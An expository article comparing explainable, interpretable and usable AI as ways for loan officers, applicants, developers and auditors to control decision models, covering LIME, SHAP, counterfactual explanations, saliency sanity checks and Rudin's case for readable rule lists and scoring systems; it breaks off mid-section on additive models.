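# Explainable, interpretable and usable AI: three routes to keeping users in control

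## What user control means and how the five terms differ

Banks, hospitals, courts and landlords use machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from past data, to advise on decisions about people. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that even their builders cannot easily follow how an input leads to an output. User control means that the people who operate such a system, or are affected by it, can steer it in advance, override an output, correct its later behaviour, contest a decision or audit the whole system. Researchers have tried to provide this control by three technical routes. Explainable AI keeps the opaque model and explains its outputs, interpretable AI replaces it with a model that people can read, and usable AI focuses on the controls themselves. Responsible AI and trustworthy AI add duties for the organisations that build and run the systems.

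### One refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on past borrowers' repayment records and uses it to estimate the chance that a new applicant will default. The estimate for one applicant is too high, and the bank turns her down. Her file mistakenly lists a $1,000 debt that she has already paid off.

The loan officer needs to know that the debt affected the result, and needs permission to overrule that result, which the officer may not have. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application as one of six scenarios. It distinguishes a system's operators, here the customer-facing staff, from its executors, the senior employees who set the rule that turns an estimate into a decision. In this arrangement the officer only passes on the decision, so giving the officer an explanation does not help the applicant.

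The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and she never uses the system. She needs a reason for the refusal and someone at the bank who is required to look at her evidence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a reason she might receive: she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. It would alert this applicant to the error, since she knows that she has paid, but it would not reopen her case.

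The developer can conclude little from one applicant's explanation. The error about the paid-off debt may be a clerical slip or a fault in a data feed that affects thousands of files. To find out which, the developer needs error records from many cases and access to the data and the training process. An outside auditor, such as a financial regulator or ombudsman, needs the same records and access, without the bank choosing what to show. Tomsett and colleagues call this role the examiner. They also list data subjects as a role, in this case the earlier borrowers whose records were used in training and who may not know it.

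An explanation that helps one of these people can worry another. A lender may fear, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, that an applicant who understands the model well will game it. Rudin doubts the general argument for secrecy, because the steps that raise a credit score ought to make someone a better credit risk, and a score that people can game was probably badly designed. The standards bodies ISO and IEC also divide people by role in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), which has separate objectives for the AI user, developer, auditor and subject.

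### Five kinds of control, four steps

Every kind of control requires a person to notice a possible fault, judge whether it is real, and act, and the action must then take effect. If any step fails, the control fails. Steering differs slightly because the person acts on a fault they expect rather than one they have seen.

| Kind of control | Who exercises it over the loan model | What they must notice and judge | What they must be able to do |
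|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Senior staff at the bank | That debt records are often out of date | Set a rule in advance, such as a manual check before any refusal over a small debt |
| Override | Loan officer | That this refusal is wrong | Replace it with an approval that stands |
| Correct | Developer | That the same error recurs | Repair the data or retrain the model so that later outputs change |
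| Contest | Applicant | That the decision rests on a mistake or an unfair ground | Put evidence before someone with the power to decide again |
| Audit | Regulator | That the pattern of decisions breaks a standard | Obtain the records and make the bank act on the findings |

Research on human oversight identifies much the same steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the causal influence to take it. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight, where officials enforce rules and contracts. These correspond to overriding, correcting and, roughly, auditing. Contesting has no obvious place among them because the paper defines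 oversight as the work of people whom an organisation has assigned to it, which excludes the applicant who contests a decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds two conditions that concern the person: self-control and fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job properly. An effective overseer also needs epistemic access (knowing enough) and causal power (being able to change the outcome). An officer who sees that a debt is wrong and has the authority to override it, but doesn't care enough to act, fails on intentions alone, and no explanation would help. Gaube and colleagues consider a different failure the most critical, in which an organisation makes its staff responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of preventing it, which creates an illusion of control.

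Even a willing and authorised user needs information that fits the action they want to take. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 people in education and medicine about what they do with the information that accompanies an AI output, and identified 12 categories of information and 60 actions. The sample is too small to show how common any of these actions is, but one standard explanation probably would not support such a wide range of them.

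### The five terms

Explainable AI leaves a model opaque and gives people a separate account of its outputs. Researchers call this account a post-hoc explanation because another method generates it after the model produces an output. Interpretable AI builds a model whose own decision logic a person can read and follow, such as a loan score that adds and subtracts a few whole-number points for income, debts and missed payments.

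Many authors use "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022) report that researchers also use "transparent", "understandable" and even "responsible" AI interchangeably with these terms. The ISO/IEC specification lists both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components as technical approaches towards explainability, which makes interpretable AI a type of explainable AI.

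"Usable AI" has the least settled meaning of the five terms. In the sense closest to control, it means judging a system by whether its users can direct, check, stop and change it in their actual task. The phrase goes back at least to a workshop at a 2008 conference on human-computer interaction, where Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues (2008), in *Usable Artificial Intelligence*, called for a balance of assistance and control. The workshop led to a journal issue edited by Jameson, Spaulding and Yorke-Smith. Their *Introduction to the Special Issue on “Usable AI”* (2009) gives no formal definition beyond requiring that systems take account of human needs, capabilities and contexts of use. It also warns that adding AI to a system can make it less predictable and less controllable, and that many of the remedies require changes to the AI technology as well as to the user interface.

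Later authors have classified usability differently. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) treats it as one ingredient of trustworthiness and uses the traditional checklist of intuitiveness, ease of learning, efficiency, memorability and proneness to error. Haque and colleagues treat it as one of five effects that explanations can have on users. Usability in either sense doesn't guarantee control. A loan officer could find a program quick to learn and pleasant to use, and still have no way to reverse a refusal.

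The remaining two terms are easier to keep apart. Responsible AI means the duties and practices of the organisations that build and deploy a system. Haque and colleagues describe it as a governance framework of guidelines and policies that covers design, monitoring and awareness. Trustworthy AI means the properties, such as safety, fairness and transparency, that would justify relying on a system. A bank may have a conscientious review committee, which is part of responsible AI, and still run a model that is not trustworthy because it treats some applicants unfairly.

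### Three ways to separate explainable from interpretable

Authors who distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable" do so in different ways. Rudin bases the distinction on how the model is built. She uses "explanation" for a second model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. An interpretable model needs no second model, because its builders have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A bank's ten-line points score would therefore be a black box to applicants while the bank kept it secret.

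*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367), uses the psychology of the user to distinguish explanation from interpretation. On this account, an explanation describes how a result came about, and an interpretation tells a person what the result means for their purposes and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic. The report draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store precise and rough versions of the same information in parallel and prefer to base decisions on the roughest version that still makes a meaningful distinction.

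In Broniatowski's longer example, a landlord's model recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The explanation lists the coefficients of a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight and converts the sum into a probability, and shows that the probability fell below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, and that the remedy is to acquire one. Rudin uses the two terms almost the other way round. She would call a short list of weights that a person can follow an interpretable model, while Broniatowski would treat it as material for an explanation. If a separate method produced a plain sentence about rental history for an opaque model, Rudin would call that sentence an explanation and Broniatowski would call it an interpretation. Two suppliers could therefore each promise a bank an "interpretable"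 system and deliver entirely different things.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues for moving past post-hoc explanation altogether. Its glossary stays close to Rudin's definitions but also specifies who should be able to understand an interpretable model. It defines explainable AI as using a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance, and interpretable AI as a "glass-box" model that developers and domain experts can understand directly. The latter definition does not include ordinary end users, so a model could qualify as interpretable even if a loan applicant understood none of it. The paper calls its definitions provisional and does not claim to settle the dispute.

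Their glossary also treats any explanation of a true black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computed. They reason that if the second model matched the original completely, people could simply read the second model, and the original would no longer be a black box. Rudin makes the same argument. It is sound for an explanation that claims to stand in for the whole model, but has less force against one that makes a narrower claim. For example, "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of an opaque model, and anyone able to run the model again can test it. Such a statement is weak because it leaves so much out. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this defect separately from unfaithfulness, since an explanation can be correct and still too coarse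 to give insight.

Rudin's distinction is the more practical way to sort the technical approaches for questions of control, because anyone with access to a system can check whether its account of a decision is the decision logic itself or something produced separately. Broniatowski's distinction is then a test for both kinds of system, because a user who cannot tell what an output means for the case at hand will not get past the first step of control.

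### Where the routes compete and where they combine

A bank with a fixed budget has to choose where to spend it. Rudin, who argues for readable models, concedes that they take more computation and expert labour to build, and many organisations have no analysts with the training. Explanation methods are usually easier to run on a model that already exists, but when something goes wrong, the developer has to troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it.

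Machine-learning researchers also propose new ways to explain AI far more often than they study what people can do with the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. The model's classifications matched the team's own in 88% of a small sample. The count leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so the figures describe only one research community.

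The law can also influence whether a company uses a readable model or a post-hoc explanation. Rudin read the European Union's data protection regulation as requiring an explanation but not clearly requiring it to be accurate or complete. A bank that can comply with a post-hoc explanation has less reason to pay for a readable model. The US credit rule that Broniatowski quotes is stricter because it requires lenders to accurately describe the factors they "actually considered or scored".

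Each route also requires work from different people. Builders have to put in the effort to make a model readable before anyone uses it. With post-hoc explanations, the loan officer has to read each one, decide whether to believe it and compare it with the file, perhaps dozens of times a day. Controls take up interface designers' time at first and users' time from then on. Organisational duties fall on managers and compliance staff, who may never see an individual case.

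A bank can combine these approaches. A readable score still needs an override that works, and an appeal form is more useful to an applicant who has received a specific reason. Gaube and colleagues list explainability, clear responsibilities and enough time among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight. The editors of the 2009 journal issue had already argued for a "binocular view", in which designers treat the algorithm and the user's interaction with it as a single problem. There are fewer ways to combine the approaches with language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that no language model that is interpretable by design is yet known, and that post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

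### Measuring a person and an AI together

Comparing the routes requires a measure of whether people decide better with them. For overriding, two rates do most of the work. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define the agreement rate as the share of correct AI outputs that users accept, and the error recovery rate as the share of wrong AI outputs that users reject and replace with the right answer. If *a* is the AI's own accuracy, then:

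accuracy of person plus AI = *a* × agreement rate + (1 − *a*) × error recovery rate

In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI was right on 60% of the logic questions. Participants who saw its answers with written explanations accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which is the accuracy they reported.

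The person improves on the AI alone only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, that is, if (1 − *a*) × error recovery rate is greater than *a* × (1 − agreement rate). At 60% AI accuracy and 89.2% agreement, a recovery rate above 16.2% is enough. At 95% accuracy and the same agreement rate, the person would spoil about 10% of all answers, and even correcting every AI error would recover only 5%. As AI accuracy rises, the benefit of an override depends more on users leaving correct outputs alone.

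The formula assumes that users who accept an output adopt it as their own answer, and that users who reject a correct output end up with a wrong one. Both assumptions hold for a multiple-choice question with a single right answer. They hold less well when a user accepts half of a draft letter, or when several treatments would suit a patient. A low recovery rate can also differ from overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, because a user may reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. The formula gives every error equal weight, though refusing a sound borrower and lending to a bad one harm different people to different degrees. A bank also cannot calculate either rate from its own records alone, because it never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

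## Explaining an opaque model after the fact

A bank that already runs an accurate but opaque risk model can keep it and use a second program to explain each output. There are serious arguments for this approach. Explanation methods differ in what they compute, which affects what a loan officer or an applicant can do with the result.

### The case for explaining afterwards

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. A simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler approximation, which they call an explanation model. If a bank gave up accuracy to get a readable model, it would turn away more sound borrowers and lend to more people who default. Post-hoc explanation is meant to let the bank keep the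 more accurate model and still explain its predictions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs will also work on models that nobody has built yet. Developers can also use such a method to compare models of different kinds. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on messages held back for testing, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 22% of messages contained that word, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" group. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection and would probably have failed on messages from elsewhere.

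Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue from the position of the person affected by a decision. An explanation should help her understand why she got this decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a different one next time. None of these aims requires the bank to publish the model's internal logic, which might reveal trade secrets, or requires her to understand that logic. Unlike Rudin, the three authors hold that the EU's data protection regulation creates no legally binding right to an explanation. They argue instead that giving reasons has social and ethical value, and they want explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those a person helped make.

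The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) shared much of this thinking when it began a four-year Explainable AI programme in 2017. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides about the programme, lists questions that users of opaque systems have, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The programme was therefore concerned with control as well as understanding. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, report that the research teams were testing whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. They describe the goal as systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust, including models that were more explainable in themselves. Afroogh and colleagues argue that in practice the programme made post-hoc methods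 mainstream and left inherently interpretable designs as something of an afterthought.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. To explain one output, a program goes through five steps:

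1. It describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the recorded outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

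In symbols, the explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² and π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the original case and each *z* is an altered copy. L measures how badly *g* reproduces the opaque model's outputs. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues do by limiting the number of parts in the explanation. With 5,000 copies, their laptop took under three seconds to explain an output from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

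They also describe where the method fails. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of image patches can express the reason. A weighted sum also can't be faithful to a model whose behaviour is complicated even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing users that figure, so that a loan officer, for example, would at least know when to distrust an explanation.

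### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players in this case are the model's input features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this applicant and a baseline output. Each feature receives the average of what it adds when the features enter one at a time, in every possible order:

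φᵢ = Σ (*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The number of features is *n*. The sum runs over every set *S* of features without feature *i*, and *s* is the size of that set. *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.10 for an applicant with neither low income nor high debt. The risk is 0.20 with low income alone, 0.30 with high debt alone and 0.70 with both. For an applicant who has both, the factors can enter in two orders:

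| Order | Added by low income | Added by high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income enters first | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| High debt enters first | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two values sum to 0.60, the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.70. But the value for low income, 0.25, understates how much a better income would help the applicant. Removing low income takes her risk from 0.70 to 0.30, a fall of 0.40. The two factors together add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula credits half of that joint effect to each, but removing either factor removes all of it. If the bank lends at any risk below 0.40, an applicant who subtracted 0.25 would expect a risk of 0.45 and another refusal, when a better income alone would get her the loan.

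A Shapley value can also overstate the effect of changing an input. If either factor alone raised the risk to 0.70 and the second raised it no further, each would have a Shapley value of 0.30, yet removing only one would leave the risk at 0.70. A Shapley value is an input's share of a prediction, but a person who wants to act needs to know the effect of a change. The two are equal only when the model adds up the contributions of its inputs. For any other model, the user should find the effect by changing the input and running the model again.

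Lundberg and Lee defend the formula by proving that it is the only one of its type with three properties. First, the values plus the baseline add up to the model's output. Second, a feature that is absent from the case gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's value does not fall. LIME guarantees neither the first nor the third property, because its designers chose the weighting by judgement. With a different weighting, the same regression can compute Shapley values, a method Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP.

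The four risks above show how much the weighting matters. If LIME's regression counts all four combinations equally, it also gives low income a weight of 0.25, but its total for this applicant is 0.625 instead of 0.70. As σ shrinks and the combinations nearest to her dominate, the weight approaches 0.40. That happens to be the number she needs, but a user who saw only the result could not tell which setting the bank had used. Lundberg and Lee's proof therefore establishes how to divide a prediction fairly, given their three properties, but not whether the user needs such a division.

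Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the feature might have taken. Programs often simplify this by assuming that features are independent, so the average can include unlikely people, such as an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample.

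### Counterfactuals: searching for the nearest different outcome

Wachter and colleagues skip the division of credit and look for a change that would alter the result. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered case *x*′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

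The target output is *y*′, for example a risk just low enough for approval. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the applicant's real details. The program solves for *x*′, raises λ to give the target more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to *y*′. Starting the search from different random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

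The distance *d* adds up the change in each input, after dividing it by that input's typical spread in the data:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, meaning the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of employment on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes favours answers that alter only a few inputs, and people find these answers easier to use.

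A poor choice of distance measure can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. When they used plain squared distances and restricted race to its two recorded values, the suggested change for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4. When they scaled each input by its spread, the suggestion for the same student was a grade average of 2.9 and a much better exam score.

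Counterfactuals can help reveal discrimination. In the same experiment, the search changed Black students' recorded race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs on which the decision depends. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

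With a lending threshold of 0.40, the applicant with low income and high debt would get the loan if she had either a higher income or less debt. She needs to be given both counterfactuals because she may be able to change only one of the two, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several for this reason. Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays fixed. A new job might raise her income but shorten her time with her current employer, which the model may also count. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of such linked changes together, but the method includes no information about what causes what.

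Images are harder to explain this way, because the same search can find changes too small for anyone to see that make a network label a picture as something else entirely. Such an altered picture is close to the original, but it doesn't help explain the network's decision. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable until researchers can better describe which altered images are realistic.

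### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

An explanation can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Many of these maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

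They first replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. A map that depends on what the network had learned should change as well. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, also stayed the same. A developer using Guided Backpropagation or Guided GradCAM to debug a model would therefore see the same map whether the network's weights were trained or random.

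For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. These networks scored above 95% on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. On images of handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned its shape. The method's maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model or training data.

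Some methods gave mixed results, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone looking at the map could easily have missed this change. A method that fails one of these tests is unsuitable for debugging, but passing doesn't prove that its maps are faithful.

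Critics of these tests replied that the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks in which an image contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer one over the other. This weakens the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, but the paper acknowledges a deeper problem that remains, which is that nobody knows what the correct map is.

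Researchers nevertheless began using the checks to assess new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them from models that label a whole image to models that locate objects within it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to its own new image classifier and reported that the maps changed substantially, as they should. A developer choosing a method can at least ask whether it has passed this test.

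### When methods disagree

A user who cannot check one explanation might compare it with another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal where two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

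The team then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. One measure was the share of top features that two methods had in common. A stricter one counted only features that held the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk records with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs gave opposed rankings for multiple defendants. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

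Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a Shapley value describes a share of the total, so the two can differ and both be correct. The results partly fit this explanation. On the criminal-risk records, plain gradients consistently agreed with a smoothed version of themselves and disagreed with methods that multiply the gradient by the input. But a user who sees only a bar labelled "importance" cannot tell which kind of number it is. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners, 86% of the responses on how to resolve the conflict were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing. Earlier studies that they review found that people can deliberately make such explanations misleading.

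One later response was to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. This would spare the loan officer conflicting reasons, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The bank also has to retrain its model, which gives up the original appeal of explaining a model after the fact. The paper treats explanations in general as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

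Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and about three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Explanations may still help these respondents, but their own satisfaction is weak evidence of that.

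### Whether people understand correct explanations better

Researchers put so much work into faithfulness because they assume that people will understand a more faithful explanation better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. A peak in one stretch of the line meant A, and a valley there meant B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a shaded region, to find the stretch that counted.

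The shading covered the right stretch completely for one group and was partly displaced for the other three. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

| Overlap of shading with the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
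| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse when explanations were at 70% or 55% correctness than at 100%. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop in performance of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. They interpret these results as a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which an explanation is of little use. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who raised a method's correctness from 55% to 70% would not help its users.

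Even perfect explanations were not enough for many participants. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed close to guessing. When Baer and colleagues asked those 23 what pattern the AI was using, 11 described the wrong one or none. Participants could see from the shading where to look, but they still had to work out the pattern themselves.

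Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than chance, 37% agreed. A bank that asked its loan officers whether the explanations were clear would learn little about whether the explanations were correct or useful.

The experiment has limits. It used a rule written by the researchers instead of a real AI, because they needed to know the true explanation to distort it by a set amount. Every group received some explanation, so the study cannot show whether a poor one is worse than none. The researchers also designed the jagged lines so that prior knowledge would not help, whereas loan officers know something about debt and income. That knowledge might let an officer notice a bad explanation, or fill the gaps in it with a plausible story.

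### What the route requires of the model and the user

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only query access, the ability to run the model on new inputs and see the outputs. A company that rents a model over the internet can use them if it can afford thousands of runs per explanation. SHAP also needs a set of typical cases to fill in missing features. Most saliency maps require gradients, and therefore access to the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues also use gradients to search for counterfactuals efficiently. Moshkovitz and colleagues also count language models' reasoning traces as post-hoc methods, along with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label.

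A loan applicant usually has none of this access. The bank runs the method, picks the settings and decides which of several true counterfactuals to show her. She can test the one she receives only by changing her circumstances and applying again, and by then the bank may have replaced the model.

The user has to infer how the model behaves from a partial explanation. A counterfactual is the easiest to interpret because it gives a change and its result. A list of attributions is harder. A loan officer who reads "low income 0.25, high debt 0.35" has to know that these numbers are shares relative to a baseline, that neither is the effect of removing the factor, and that they describe the model rather than the borrower. The officer still has to decide whether the model is wrong about this applicant. If a clerical error lists a debt she has already paid, even a perfectly faithful explanation will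 show only that the debt counted against her, and someone has to check her file to find the error.

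## Building models that people can read

Rudin has made the best-known case for building interpretable models. She argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that, for many high-stakes decisions, a readable model would predict just as well.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that any simpler explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. In her example, an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time. A loan officer cannot tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong, so they have reason to doubt all of them.

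An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly while relying on different information from the model. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never does.

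She adds two practical complaints. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. A judge who cannot see the calculation does not know how much to adjust the score, or even that it needs adjusting. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independent of the others, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

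Readable models are useful only if they are accurate enough. Rudin says she has worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance and has not yet found a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for structured data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

Rudin compares COMPAS with a short rule list that a program called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida:

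1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. The list is therefore a good substitute for COMPAS, but this doesn't show that either is accurate enough to decide who goes to jail. The list is also easier to challenge. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and a defence lawyer can dispute that rule without hiring a statistician. Rudin suspects from the documentation that COMPAS would be readable too if its owner published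 the model.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, and at 0.01 the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time and then prune them, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude large groups of lists without testing them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

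A scoring system adds up whole-number points for a few factors. Suppose a bank gives an applicant two points for a missed payment in the past year and one point for debts above half of annual income, and subtracts one point for five years in the same job. An applicant with all three scores two. If the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error, a loan officer can subtract two points by hand and see at once whether the decision changes.

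Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but making them accurate is hard. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers tends to make it less accurate. RiskSLIM, another program that Rudin describes, searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit the data, with a penalty for each factor it uses. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical score by adding, removing and rounding factors himself before RiskSLIM helped him finish it.

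A scoring system can be readable and still be unjust. Rudin traces scoring systems to a 1928 parole model that gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Its readers could see the prejudice, but that did not protect anyone as long as the officials shared the prejudice.

### Additive models

Rule lists and scores treat most inputs crudely, for example by dividing age into a few bands. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

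*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

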